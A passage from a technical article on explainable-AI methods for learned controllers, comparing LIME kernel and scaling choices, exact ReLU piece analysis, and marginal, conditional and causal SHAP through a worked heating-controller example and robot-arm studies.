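A slope of 0.25 per degree of shortfall is hard to compare with a slope of 0.02 per degree outdoors, because a one-degree change is large for a heated room but small for the weather. When binning is off, the package therefore divides each input by its standard deviation in the training data before fitting, so each coefficient gives the change in the action when that input changes by one standard deviation. In a GitHub discussion opened by the user AdamBacon1257624653 (2018), the package's owner explains that this scaling makes the weights of different inputs comparable.

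The result depends on the data that supplied the spreads. The table gives the sizes of the controller's local slopes under three choices, ignoring their signs:

| Source of the spreads | Spread of e and w | Coefficient of e | Coefficient of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | – | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Four logged states | 0.5 and 11.2 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| Wide box | 5.8 and 17.3 | 1.44 | 0.35 |

LIME ranks the weather first when its samples are based on the log and the room temperature first when they are based on the wide box, even though the local slopes are the same. The room temperature varies little in the log because the controller keeps it close to its set-point, whereas the wide box includes temperatures up to 10 degrees above or below the set-point.

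The value of 1.44 is larger than the output's whole range of 0 to 1, so it can't describe a change that the controller would make. An unweighted fit to samples from the whole wide box would include the flat stretches and give 0.41 and 0.07, in the same order.

Changing the training data also changes the kernel, because the package measures distance in spreads. For two inputs, the default width is 1.06 spreads, which is about half a degree of shortfall with the log and about 6 degrees with the wide box. Two LIME explanations of the same action can therefore differ in their samples, weights and units at once. Dividing each coefficient by its input's spread restores the physical units, but it doesn't remove the effect of the samples and weights on the fit.

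Either scaling can be appropriate. Multiplying the slopes by the logged spreads shows which input usually moves the output more in operation, while the unscaled slopes show how much one more degree would change the output. Multiplying the unscaled slope by a particular input change most clearly shows how the controller will respond to that change.

### How the kernel width can cancel a coefficient

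Garreau and von Luxburg worked out which coefficients LIME returns for a linear model when the number of samples is large. They kept the bins but simplified other parts of the method. The training data follow a bell curve with the same spread for every input, there is no penalty term, and the distance is the ordinary distance between the altered state and the explained one. For an input with slope aⱼ, the coefficient is

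βⱼ = −aⱼθⱼ / (αⱼ(1 − αⱼ))

where αⱼ is the share of the total weight that lies inside the explained state's bin, and θⱼ depends on the difference in weighted density between the bin's upper and lower edges. The formula is equivalent to the slope multiplied by the difference between two weighted averages of the input, one inside the bin and one outside it.

This is partly reassuring. The coefficient is proportional to the slope, so an input that the linear model ignores gets zero. But the difference between the averages can also be zero or negative. After weighting, the samples follow a bell curve with its centre at

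(ν²μ + σ²ξ) / (ν² + σ²)

where μ and σ are the mean and spread of the training data and ξ is the value being explained. With a narrow kernel the centre is close to ξ, and with a wide one it is close to μ. If it falls exactly halfway between the edges of the bin, the averages inside and outside are equal and the coefficient vanishes.

The heating controller shows how easily this happens. Suppose the shortfalls in the training data have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 degree, and we explain a shortfall of 0.5 degrees. The bin runs from 0 to 0.67, and the controller's slope is 0.25, with its limits left aside:

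| Kernel width | Coefficient of e |
|---|---|
| 0.5 degrees | −0.028 |
| 0.69 degrees | 0 |
| 1 degree | 0.032 |
| No weighting | 0.108 |

An engineer who tried only the width of 0.69 would conclude that the controller ignores the room temperature. A much narrower kernel does not help, because nearly all the weight then falls on samples in the same bin as the explained state. Every input to the linear model is 1 for those samples, so the model can fit only a constant.

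*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* analyses the package's own weighting, which depends only on which inputs changed bins. With this weighting, the kernel width can't reduce a linear model's coefficient to zero. Changing the width scales the weights of all samples outside an input's bin by the same factor, so their average stays the same, and the coefficient in the example would be 0.108 at every width. The number of bins can still reduce it to zero. With three bins and symmetric data, the middle bin has the same average as the two outer bins combined, so the coefficient is zero for any state in the middle bin.

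For nonlinear models, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* finds that the kernel width can reverse a coefficient's sign. The documentation of ELI5, another explanation library, also warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can lead to opposite explanations. Most learned controllers are nonlinear, so repeating the explanation with half and double the kernel width is a sensible minimum check. If a coefficient's sign changes, the engineer should report the sign only together with the kernel width that produced it.

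### Choosing the width automatically

Porcari, Breschi and Formentin (2025), in *AutoLIME and PWA-LIME*, choose the kernel width by optimisation. They explain neural networks that predict how a physical system will move. These networks, like controllers, are functions of the current state, so the same procedure could be applied to a controller.

AutoLIME's inner level fits an ordinary weighted linear model, without bins, for a given kernel width. Its outer level looks for the width with the smallest total error. To compute this total, it divides the model's errors by their spread and adds them up with the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. Because of the division, the total depends more on how often noticeable errors occur than on how large they are. Porcari and colleagues intend this to rule out both very narrow kernels, which follow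 a handful of samples, and very wide ones, which are slightly wrong almost everywhere.

AutoLIME was tested on a simulated disc with an off-centre weight, driven by a motor. A small neural network predicts the disc's next angle and speed from its current angle, speed and motor voltage. The kernel setting κ works in the opposite direction to ν. A value of zero weights all samples equally, and larger values narrow the neighbourhood. At an angle of π, where the network is almost linear, AutoLIME set κ to 0.256, which gives a wider neighbourhood than the standard value of 1. At π/2, where the network is strongly curved, it set κ to 3.377, which gives a narrower one. Both changes were in the expected direction.

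The contrast is smaller than it appears from these numbers, because κ is relative to the spread of the samples, and Porcari and colleagues sampled twice as widely in the second test. After weighting, the samples have an effective spread of s/√(1 + 2κ), where s is the spread of the sampled angles. The effective spread was 0.41 radians in the first test and 0.36 in the second. AutoLIME therefore mostly compensated for the wider sampling, which is useful because it makes the explanation less dependent on an arbitrary choice.

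The second test is also of little use for judging slopes. The disc's true equation depends on the sine of the angle, which peaks at π/2. The curve is symmetric around its peak, so the fitted slope there is zero for any kernel width, and a narrower kernel mainly corrects the height of the line. In the first test, the slope fitted to the same equation is about 8% flatter than the exact slope at the chosen width, 12% flatter without weighting, and 4% flatter at κ = 1. Porcari and colleagues accept some flattening in return for a more stable fit. They present their results as charts without error figures and did not measure how much the explanations varied between repeated runs.

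### Covering several operating conditions

A single LIME explanation describes one state, but an engineer often wants to know how a system behaves across its range. PWA-LIME (piecewise affine LIME) divides a large set of samples into clusters and explains the centre of each with AutoLIME. It groups samples by how close they are to one another and how well a shared linear model predicts their outputs. Nearby samples that follow different rules can therefore end up in different clusters.

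For the disc, Porcari and colleagues drew 2,000 states uniformly, with angles covering one and a half turns. Five clusters captured the main rises and falls of the predicted speed. With only two clusters, the explanation at a cluster's centre often differed from the average behaviour in the cluster. One centre lay at a minimum of the curve, so the local line ran below the average one. Another lay at an inflection point, and the two lines had different slopes. Porcari and colleagues treat such mismatches as useful information about the curve, but the mismatches can also be a sign of too few clusters.

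This method would suit the heating controller, with one cluster for states where the heating is off, one for states at full output and one for states in between. But the user chooses both the number of clusters and the range of the samples. A range that extends far into the flat stretches would move the centres of the outer clusters away from normal room temperatures.

### Exact linear pieces

Some networks, most commonly those built from ReLU neurons, are piecewise linear, so their slopes can be calculated exactly instead of estimated from samples. A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted input or zero, whichever is larger. As long as no neuron switches between the two, the network is a linear formula. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) describes OpenBox, a method that runs the network on one state, records which neurons are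 active, and multiplies the weights of the active ones to get the formula's exact coefficients. The same calculation gives the boundaries of the region where those coefficients hold.

The heating controller is a small network of this kind, because its clip can be written with two ReLU neurons:

u = ReLU(0.25e + 0.02(20 − w)) − ReLU(0.25e + 0.02(20 − w) − 1)

Two neurons allow four on/off patterns, but the second can't be active without the first, so only three occur. The pattern (1, 0) belongs to the piece with slopes of 0.25 and −0.02. At 0 °C outside, this piece covers shortfalls from −1.6 to 2.4 degrees. It fills the narrow box but only 20% of the wide box. The heating is off in 46% of the wide box and at full output in 34%. These percentages account for the flattened slope without requiring a choice of kernel width.

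Larger networks also use far fewer pieces than they could. Chu and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and 22 hidden neurons, which allow about 4.2 million patterns, and found 266 of them among its 20,000 training points. But OpenBox lists only the pieces that contain a training point. Listing every piece in a declared range would require searching for every pattern that can occur within the limits, which may be impractical for a network with hundreds of neurons.

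Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME on two tasks, telling ankle boots from bags and coats from pullovers, with 600 test images for each. OpenBox reproduced the network's predictions exactly. LIME's linear models came close on the first task but were far off on the second, and some predicted probabilities below 0 or above 1. They also compared each image's explanation with that of its most similar neighbour. OpenBox gave identical explanations for about half of the pairs, while LIME's explanations were less alike throughout. This comparison favours OpenBox because, by design, it gives the same explanation to every image in the same linear piece of the network. Images with 784 inputs are also harder for LIME to sample than a controller with a few sensors.

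Finding the exact pieces requires the network's weights, whereas LIME only has to run the controller. The exact method also doesn't work for smooth neurons such as those in the disc model. And a piece can be too small for its slope to be much use in predicting the effect of a change of practical size. If a heating network's slope changed every hundredth of a degree, an operator would learn more from a LIME fit across one degree. When a piece is wide, as in the heating example, its exact coefficients and boundaries explain the controller's response better than a LIME fit does.

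## Input combinations that never occur together

LIME's default sampler draws each input separately, and SHAP combines values from two different states, so both can give the controller readings that would never occur together. This is especially likely with controllers because their inputs depend strongly on one another.

### Why the inputs depend on each other

Some of the dependence comes from physics. A robot's joint angles determine where its gripper is, so a controller that reads both the angles and the gripper's position gets much the same information twice. Engineers also create dependence by installing redundant sensors. Two thermometers on the same outside wall should give nearly the same reading, and a controller may treat a large difference as a fault. A mixed input that takes one reading from a January night and the other from a May afternoon can trigger the fault response, which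 SHAP then averages into its explanation of an ordinary decision.

Feedback also makes the inputs depend on each other. In the heating example, the weather determines how far the room settles below its set-point, and a controller that reacts more strongly changes this relationship, even in the same house and climate.

### Eight mixed inputs from four real states

In the heating log, the indoor shortfall e and the outdoor temperature w have a correlation of −0.89. To explain the state e = 1, w = 0, marginal SHAP keeps one input at a time and takes the other from each logged state:

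| Input kept | Background state (e, w) | Mixed input (e, w) | Output | In the log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | (0, 20) | (1, 20) | 0.25 | no |
| e = 1 | (0, 10) | (1, 10) | 0.45 | no |
| e = 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.65 | yes |
| e = 1 | (1, −10) | (1, −10) | 0.85 | yes |
| w = 0 | (0, 20) | (0, 0) | 0.40 | no |
| w = 0 | (0, 10) | (0, 0) | 0.40 | no |
| w = 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.65 | yes |
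| w = 0 | (1, −10) | (1, 0) | 0.65 | yes |

Four of the eight mixed inputs never occurred, although every background state did. A cleaner or longer log would not prevent this, because mixing breaks the dependence between the input variables.

A combination that is missing from the log may still be possible. The room could be at its set-point in freezing weather if the sun shone through the windows, and it could be a degree too cold when it is 10 °C outside if someone had left a door open. But with a set-point of 20 °C, the input (1, 20) describes a room at 19 °C while it is 20 °C outside, which a house without cooling cannot sustain.

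With more inputs, almost none of the mixed combinations appear in the log. The simulated car of Liessner and colleagues has seven inputs, so there are 126 subsets that keep some but not all of the explained state's values. Filling in the rest from each of 100 background states gives 12,600 mixed inputs. If the explained state shares no exact reading with the background, practically none of them will match a logged state.

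### Two definitions of an absent input

Marginal and conditional SHAP use the same Shapley formula but define v(C), the action when the controller knows only the inputs in C, differently:

marginal: v(C) = E[ f(x_C, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(C) = E[ f(x_C, X_rest) | X_C = x_C ]

Here f is the controller, x_C holds the kept values, X_rest holds the absent inputs, and E is the average over the background. The condition after the bar restricts the average to background states whose kept inputs match those of the state being explained. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region of states that real data occupy.

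For the heating log, the two definitions give these averages:

| Inputs kept | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| e = 1 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| w = 0 | 0.525 | 0.65 |
| both | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The conditional average for e = 1 covers only the two cold days, when the outputs were 0.65 and 0.85. Only one logged state has w = 0, and its output was 0.65. The conditional attributions are therefore

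φ(e) = ½(0.75 − 0.425) + ½(0.65 − 0.65) = 0.1625

φ(w) = ½(0.65 − 0.425) + ½(0.65 − 0.75) = 0.0625

Marginal SHAP gave 0.125 and 0.10. Both pairs add up to 0.225, but conditional SHAP attributes more than two and a half times as much to the room as to the weather. In this log, cold rooms occur with cold weather, so the room temperature also provides information about the weather, and conditional SHAP attributes part of the weather's effect to the room.

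A third version draws each absent input separately, which also breaks the dependence among the absent inputs. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls this version joint-marginal and reports that the analysts in its study rated it the clearest. Their rating reflects readability, but this version produces more impossible combinations than ordinary marginal SHAP.

### The dispute over ignored inputs

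Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average but approximated it with the marginal average by assuming that the inputs are independent. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warned that KernelSHAP can give very wrong explanations when inputs depend on each other, even for a linear model. They developed ways to estimate the conditional average without assuming independence.

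Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that marginal SHAP, treated as an approximation to conditional SHAP, is itself the right definition. In their main example, two inputs are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and the model returns the first and ignores the second. When both are 1, marginal SHAP gives 0.5 to the first input and 0 to the second. Conditional SHAP gives 0.25 to each, because the first input can be inferred from the second.

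Conditional SHAP can give a non-zero attribution to an input the controller ignores without violating Shapley's nullity axiom. The axiom applies to the value function v, not to the controller, and under the conditional definition, learning the ignored input can change v. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten inputs. Conditional SHAP gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. They point out that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a forbidden input.

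Janzing and colleagues support the marginal definition with a causal argument that separates the true state of the world from the numbers the model receives. An engineer can overwrite the outdoor reading without changing the weather, so the indoor reading keeps its usual distribution. The average action after such an intervention is exactly the marginal v. A faulty sensor can have the same effect. If the outdoor thermometer sticks at 20 °C on a freezing day, the heating controller receives the input (1, 20).

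The numerical tests don't establish whether marginal or conditional SHAP is more accurate, because they use different values as the correct ones. Janzing and colleagues measured errors against aᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ), the marginal formula for a linear model, and found marginal SHAP more accurate. Aas and colleagues take the conditional values as the true ones, so marginal SHAP is wrong by definition wherever the two differ.

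Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, offer a test that depends less on the definition. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 inputs that normally agree with one another, apart from noise. In 1% of the points, the first five inputs disagreed with the rest. A model learned to identify these outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should rank those five inputs highest. Marginal SHAP failed in a quarter of cases with very little noise and in two-thirds with the most noise, while conditional SHAP failed far less often. Marginal SHAP made these errors because it combined inputs from normal points and outliers, which created new disagreements that the model flagged.

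This is strong evidence for models that react to inconsistent readings, such as the heating controller with two thermometers, but weaker for a controller whose output changes smoothly, because an unusual combination of inputs may not make such a controller act unusually.

In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a model that uses ten yes-or-no answers about drug use to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They then trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets of answers and measured how much accuracy each answer added. The results agreed with conditional SHAP averaged over the data. Conditional attributions thus show how informative an input is, whether or not the original model relies on it.

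### Debugging a network and describing its behaviour

Each definition suits a different task, and a fault in the heating controller shows why. Suppose a programming error fixes the outdoor temperature at 0 °C inside the controller, so the output becomes 0.40 + 0.25e between its limits. For the state (1, 0) the output is still 0.65, so nobody notices. Running the faulty controller on the same four logged states gives:

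| Controller | Method | Attribution of e | Attribution of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | marginal | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| Faulty | marginal | 0.125 | 0 |
| Working | conditional | 0.1625 | 0.0625 |
| Faulty | conditional | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

If the controller does not read the outdoor sensor, marginal SHAP exposes the fault because the weather's attribution drops to zero. With conditional SHAP, the weather's attribution is the same whether or not the controller reads the sensor. Only the room's attribution changes, which would lead an engineer to look in the wrong place. Marginal SHAP is therefore better for debugging a network, provided that the network's responses to the mixed inputs are meaningful.

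Suppose an operator knows only that it is 0 °C outside and wants to estimate what the heating is doing. The conditional average of 0.65 matches the log. The marginal average of 0.525 includes rooms at their set-point in freezing weather, a combination that never appears in the log. Conditional SHAP is therefore better for describing how the controller's actions relate to its inputs in normal use.

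Neither marginal nor conditional SHAP values predict what the heating will do if the weather changes. A colder day changes the outdoor reading first and the room temperature later, so predicting the heating's response requires a model of the house. In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) describes an earlier proposal to choose between the two methods by context, which called marginal SHAP "true to the model" and conditional SHAP "true to the data". The heating example supports this division, but Rozenfeld rejects the division on causal grounds.

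### The conditional framework for learned controllers

Beechey and colleagues choose the conditional definition for their framework. For a controller that picks among separate actions, they define

v(C) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) × π(s′, a)

where π(s′, a) is the probability of action a in state s′, and p(s′ | s_C) is the conditional steady-state distribution, which is the steady-state distribution limited to states in which the kept inputs have the values s_C. The formula uses only states that the controller visits while in charge.

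They prove that, of all policies that receive only the inputs in C, this v imitates the controller most closely, as measured by the average squared difference in action probabilities. This is because such a policy must respond identically to all states with the same values for those inputs, and the single number with the smallest average squared distance from several others is their mean.

The same result holds for continuous actions such as a heating output. If only e = 1 is known, the logged outputs are 0.65 and 0.85. The conditional average of 0.75 differs from each by 0.10, so its mean squared error is 0.01. The marginal average of 0.55 has a mean squared error of 0.05. However, the closest imitation need not be a sensible controller. If a car sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the average steering angle would send it straight into the obstacle.

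In the road-sign example, the car turns right at a sign that reads "right, 10 miles" and then left at one that reads "left, 2 miles", where its journey ends. It makes half its decisions at each sign. At the first sign, either the direction or the distance is enough to identify the state. Under the framework's definition, the car therefore acts like car B in the earlier example, which turned right if it could see either item, and the direction and the distance again receive 0.25 credit each.

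Yet Beechey and colleagues also state that this car's policy doesn't rely on the distances. Their example has the same structure and numbers as the one Janzing and colleagues used against conditional SHAP. Janzing and colleagues consider it an error to credit the ignored input, while Beechey and colleagues consider the equal credit reasonable because either item is enough to tell which way the car will turn.

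Beechey and colleagues give two reasons for their choice. Marginal SHAP can evaluate the controller on invalid states, such as a sign reading "left, 10 miles", and they think the resulting changes in action cannot be interpreted. They also argue that the guarantee that ignored inputs receive a value of zero matters little in practice, because neural networks tend to use every input to some degree. The faulty heating controller is a counterexample, because programming errors and disconnected sensors produce inputs with no effect. Beechey and colleagues accept that the choice may depend on the user and say their framework also works with the marginal definition.

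### Estimating the conditional average

The road-sign car has two states, so its conditional distribution is easy to calculate. Beechey and colleagues define v the same way for continuous inputs but give no worked example, because estimating the distribution was beyond the scope of their study.

The basic difficulty is that continuous readings almost never repeat. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every reading in the explained state is unique in the data, each subset matches only that state. Whichever input comes first then receives all the credit, so after averaging over the orders every input receives the same attribution, whatever the model does. They suggest counting nearby values as matches, but the result depends on how near is near enough. The heating log shows how much it can vary:

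| How the conditional average is estimated | Attribution of e | Attribution of w |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 0.1625 | 0.0625 |
| Exact matches, with slight noise in the logged shortfalls | 0.1125 | 0.1125 |
| Outdoor temperatures up to 10 °C apart count as matches | 0.204 | 0.021 |
| Straight-line relationship between e and w | 0.20 | 0.025 |

Noise too small to affect the heating is enough to make the two attributions equal, though it would hardly change them under marginal SHAP. The uncertainty here comes from the tiny log, but a long log with many inputs has a similar problem because few of its states match on several readings.

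One way around this is to train a model to predict the controller's action from the kept inputs alone. Beechey and Şimşek's FastSVERL trains a network this way, replacing each absent input with a value it never takes. States with the same kept inputs then look the same to the network, so its most accurate prediction is their average action, which is the conditional v. They prove that a flexible enough network gives exact values if it trains on states the current controller visits and training finds the best possible solution. In practice, training may not find it.

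Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, use TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial datasets that can make predictions from a new table without further training. In a simulation with eight inputs, methods that assume the data follow a bell curve were the most accurate when the data did, but much less accurate otherwise. TabPFN doesn't make this assumption, and it outperformed the other flexible methods when the correlation between neighbouring inputs was 0.5 or 0.9.

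Large numbers of inputs remain a problem. One version of the method puts rows for every subset of inputs into a single table of at most 50,000 rows. With seven inputs, each subset would get about 400 rows, but a walking robot with 17 inputs has 131,070 partial subsets, so most would get none. Olsen and Christensen tested datasets with few inputs, and none of their models was a controller.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the choice between the two definitions as unresolved and lists validating these extra models as an open problem. Work on controllers has nevertheless adopted the conditional definition. *ReShap* (2026) uses it on the grounds that simply masking inputs can produce out-of-distribution states and unreliable attributions.

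### Adding cause and effect

Outdoor temperature affects room temperature, but not the reverse. Neither marginal nor conditional SHAP takes this causal direction into account. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) defines v as the average action after an intervention in the world sets the kept inputs, which also changes anything those inputs cause.

In the heating example, setting the weather to 0 °C changes the room as well, so v(w) is the conditional average of 0.65. Setting the shortfall to one degree leaves the weather alone, so v(e) is the marginal average of 0.55. The attributions are

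φ(e) = ½(0.55 − 0.425) + ½(0.65 − 0.65) = 0.0625

φ(w) = ½(0.65 − 0.425) + ½(0.65 − 0.55) = 0.1625

These are the conditional attributions with the inputs swapped. The weather's attribution of 0.1625 is the sum of a direct effect of 0.10, through the outdoor sensor, and an indirect effect of 0.0625, through the colder room. The direct effect equals the weather's marginal attribution.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes always revealing causes before their effects. With the weather first, the weather receives 0.65 − 0.425 = 0.225 and the room receives nothing. With the room first, the room would receive 0.325 and the weather −0.10. Averaging the two orders gives the conditional attributions, 0.1625 for the room and 0.0625 for the weather. Rozenfeld proves that this holds for any model with two inputs and concludes that conditional SHAP treats correlation as causation in both directions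 at once, which for the heating controller includes the room changing the weather.

The criticism shows that conditional attributions should not be read as causes. It is weaker against Beechey and colleagues, who use the conditional average to predict an action from partial information. An input can help predict an action without causing it, just as a cold room is evidence of cold weather but doesn't cause it.

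### Joint angles and distances on a robot arm

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compares marginal and causal SHAP on a real robot arm that moves a lever to a chosen angle. The controller reads three joint angles, the gripper's opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. It outputs movements for the shoulder, elbow and wrist joints and a command to open or close the gripper. An earlier study of the task, *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021), cautioned that SHAP's assumption of independent inputs may not hold in most robotics applications.

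To collect background data, Remman and colleagues ran the trained controller on the real arm for 15 episodes with random start and target angles. They picked three moments to explain, in which the arm pushed, grasped and pulled the lever, and removed the episodes containing those moments from the background. Every background state was therefore real and on-policy, but KernelSHAP could still combine the joint angles of one moment with the distances of another, a combination the arm's geometry may rule out.

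Causal SHAP needed a causal ordering of the inputs, in which later inputs may depend on earlier ones. This ordering was written by hand: the target angle first, then the three joint angles, then the gripper opening and the two distances, and finally the lever's current angle.

At all three moments, KernelSHAP generally attributed more to the distances, and causal SHAP attributed more to the joint angles. The difference was clearest during the pull, when the two distances made up more than half of KernelSHAP's total absolute attribution for the shoulder, elbow and gripper commands. During the grasp, KernelSHAP attributed the most to the lever's current angle, whereas causal SHAP attributed the least to it overall. Remman and colleagues call this low value curious, since grasping the lever requires information about its position, and suggest that causal SHAP shifted some of the credit to inputs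 earlier in the ordering.

They acknowledge two flaws in the ordering. The target angle neither causes nor depends on any other input, but the software required a place for it, so they put it first. Its attributions were about the same under both methods, which suggests putting it first did little harm. The software also provided no way to specify that the joint angles affect only the distances, so the ordering implies that they affect the gripper opening too, which isn't necessarily true.

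The ordering may also be wrong during the grasp. It treats the lever's angle as a result of the arm's position, which makes sense while the arm is pushing or pulling. Before that, the controller moves the arm to wherever the lever is, so the arm's position depends on the lever's angle, and a single fixed ordering cannot represent both phases.

Remman and colleagues argue that the causal explanations agree better with human intuition, because the controller needs the positions of the joints it moves. But the causal ordering of the inputs came from the same intuition, and it shifts credit towards the inputs placed first. They didn't test how the arm responds when one reading changes, so their study shows that the choice of method changes how credit is divided among the inputs, but not which explanation is more accurate.

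*Causal SHAP* (2025), a separate method despite its name, learns causal links from data instead of requiring an engineer to specify them. Its evaluation restores a model's inputs in order of importance and measures how well the model then predicts. On one real dataset it scored 0.859, compared with 0.853 for SHAP that treats inputs as independent, but this gap is much smaller than the stated uncertainties of 0.023 and 0.033. The method finds the links with the PC algorithm, which assumes there are no causal loops. A controller creates one because its heating output changes the room and the room changes the next output, so the readings would first have to be separated by time.

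### Leaving out only the implausible combinations

Some methods are compromises between marginal and conditional SHAP. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) keeps the marginal mixing but averages only over plausible inputs. In the heating example, if we discard only (1, 20), where the room is colder than the air outside, the average for e = 1 rises from 0.55 to 0.65, and the attributions become 0.175 for the room and 0.05 for the weather. If we discard all four unlogged inputs, we get the conditional attributions of 0.1625 and 0.0625.

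The boundary also affects the attribution of inputs that the controller ignores. For the faulty controller that no longer reads the outdoor sensor, discarding only (1, 20) leaves the weather's attribution at zero, but discarding all four unlogged inputs raises it to 0.0625. Giving ignored inputs zero attribution is the main advantage of marginal SHAP, and in this case it survives a loose boundary based on physical limits but not a strict one based on the log.

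*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) avoids a sharp boundary by multiplying the model's output for each mixed input by that input's probability density. Rare combinations then contribute little to the attributions. But the attributions add up to a difference in the product of output and density, so an attribution of 0.10 would no longer mean a tenth of the maximum heating.

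Some marginal explanations may depend entirely on unlogged combinations. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that marginal SHAP can be completely uninformative about a model's behaviour on real data when the inputs are perfectly dependent. An engineer can check for this without estimating a conditional distribution by calculating the attributions with and without the mixed inputs that break a known physical rule. In the heating example, one impossible input, (1, 20), accounts for half of the weather's marginal attribution of 0.10.

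## Explanations outside the states the controller was trained or operated in

A neural network controller returns an action for any numeric input, even one unlike anything in its training data. SHAP and LIME therefore produce normal-looking attributions even when those attributions are based on actions that were never tested in training or operation.

### Unfamiliar inputs, unfamiliar states and drift

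Often the state being explained is ordinary and only some of the altered inputs are unusual, as in the heating example, where four of the eight mixed inputs never occurred. These unusual inputs can make the explanation unreliable, but they don't make the controller's action any less trustworthy.

In other cases, the state being explained is itself outside the distribution. Suppose a power cut leaves the room five degrees below its set-point while it is −15 °C outside. When the power returns, the heating runs at full output. With the four logged states as background data, marginal SHAP attributes 0.375 to the room and 0.20 to the weather, but the log contains none of the mixed inputs that keep a reading from this state. Conditional SHAP has no matching states to average over, because no logged state shares either reading.

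When a controller is in a state outside those it was trained or operated in, its action needs checking as well as the explanation. *Arithmetic Actor Heads and Training Stabilization for Out-of-Distribution Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that policies trained under nominal conditions may perform poorly when inputs such as passenger demand rise above the training range. SHAP attributions don't reveal this poor performance, because they add up to whatever the controller returns.

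Operating conditions can also drift away from the background while staying within the states the controller was trained on. Suppose the controller was trained on whole winters, and a cold spell now makes conditions alternate between the heating log's two cold states. Relative to the full log, the attributions average 0.125 for the room and 0.20 for the weather. Each explanation still treats the cold weather as unusual, although it has become normal. Nothing is wrong with the controller, and a newer background solves the problem. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes monitoring the distribution of a deployed model's attributions when correct answers for the new data are unavailable. For a controller, the earlier check that attributions average about zero in operation would serve this purpose.

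Whether an input counts as outside the controller's experience also depends on which records are used. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes on-policy, off-policy and unreachable states. On-policy states are those the controller reaches by following its own policy, off-policy states are those that only some other policy would reach, and unreachable states are valid but no policy can reach them. An operating log contains only on-policy states, whereas training usually adds off-policy ones.

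In the heating example, a stronger controller would hold the room at its set-point in freezing weather, and a weaker one would leave it a degree below set-point when it is 10 °C outside. The unlogged inputs (0, 0) and (1, 10) are therefore off-policy and may have occurred in training. The input (1, 20) is physically impossible, so it is much less likely to have occurred in training.

### Two controllers that match in every logged state

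A second heating controller shows how much can depend on the unlogged inputs. It adds one ReLU neuron to the original formula:

u = clip(0.25e + 0.02(20 − w) + 2 × ReLU(e + w/20 − 1.2), 0, 1)

The neuron outputs zero unless the indoor shortfall plus a twentieth of the outdoor temperature exceeds 1.2, and none of the logged states reaches that threshold.

| State (e, w) | In the log? | First controller | Second controller |
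|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 20) | yes | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 10) | yes | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| (1, 0) | yes | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| (1, −10) | yes | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| (0, 0) | no | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| (1, 10) | no | 0.45 | 1 |
| (1, 20) | no | 0.25 | 1 |

For the state (1, 0), the only average that differs is the one with e known. It rises from 0.55 to (1 + 1 + 0.65 + 0.85)/4 = 0.875, so the second controller's marginal attributions are

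φ(e) = ½(0.875 − 0.425) + ½(0.65 − 0.525) = 0.2875

φ(w) = ½(0.525 − 0.425) + ½(0.65 − 0.875) = −0.0625

The first controller's attributions were 0.125 for the room and 0.10 for the weather. For the second controller, the room's attribution is more than twice as large and the weather's has the opposite sign, although the two controllers respond identically in every logged state and to small changes around each of them. The conditional attributions use only logged states, so they are the same for both controllers, at 0.1625 for the room and 0.0625 for the weather. LIME's default settings also combine readings from different days, and they give about 0.54 for the room and −0.13 for the weather with the second controller, compared with 0.25 and 0.13 with the first.

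If the four logged states were the training data, training could not correct the extra neuron. The neuron outputs zero in all four, so changing its weight of 2 would not change any action or reduce any error. A penalty on large weights would shrink the weight, but for reasons unrelated to heating. Real controllers train on far more states, but training still cannot correct a neuron that is active only for combinations of readings missing from the training data.

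If we know only the four logged outputs and that every output lies between 0 and 1, the room's marginal attribution could be anywhere from −0.11 to 0.39, and the weather's anywhere from −0.16 to 0.34, so the log doesn't determine the sign of either. We can calculate the conditional attributions exactly from the log.

### How networks extrapolate

A network's output outside the range of its training data depends on its design. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that two-layer ReLU networks quickly become linear along any straight line leading away from the origin. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) compares small networks trained on the curve x² between −3 and 3. Beyond x = 3, the ReLU network roughly follows the tangent, 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. A network of sigmoid neurons, whose outputs are bounded, levels off near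 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU neurons, a smooth relative of ReLU, returns about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000.

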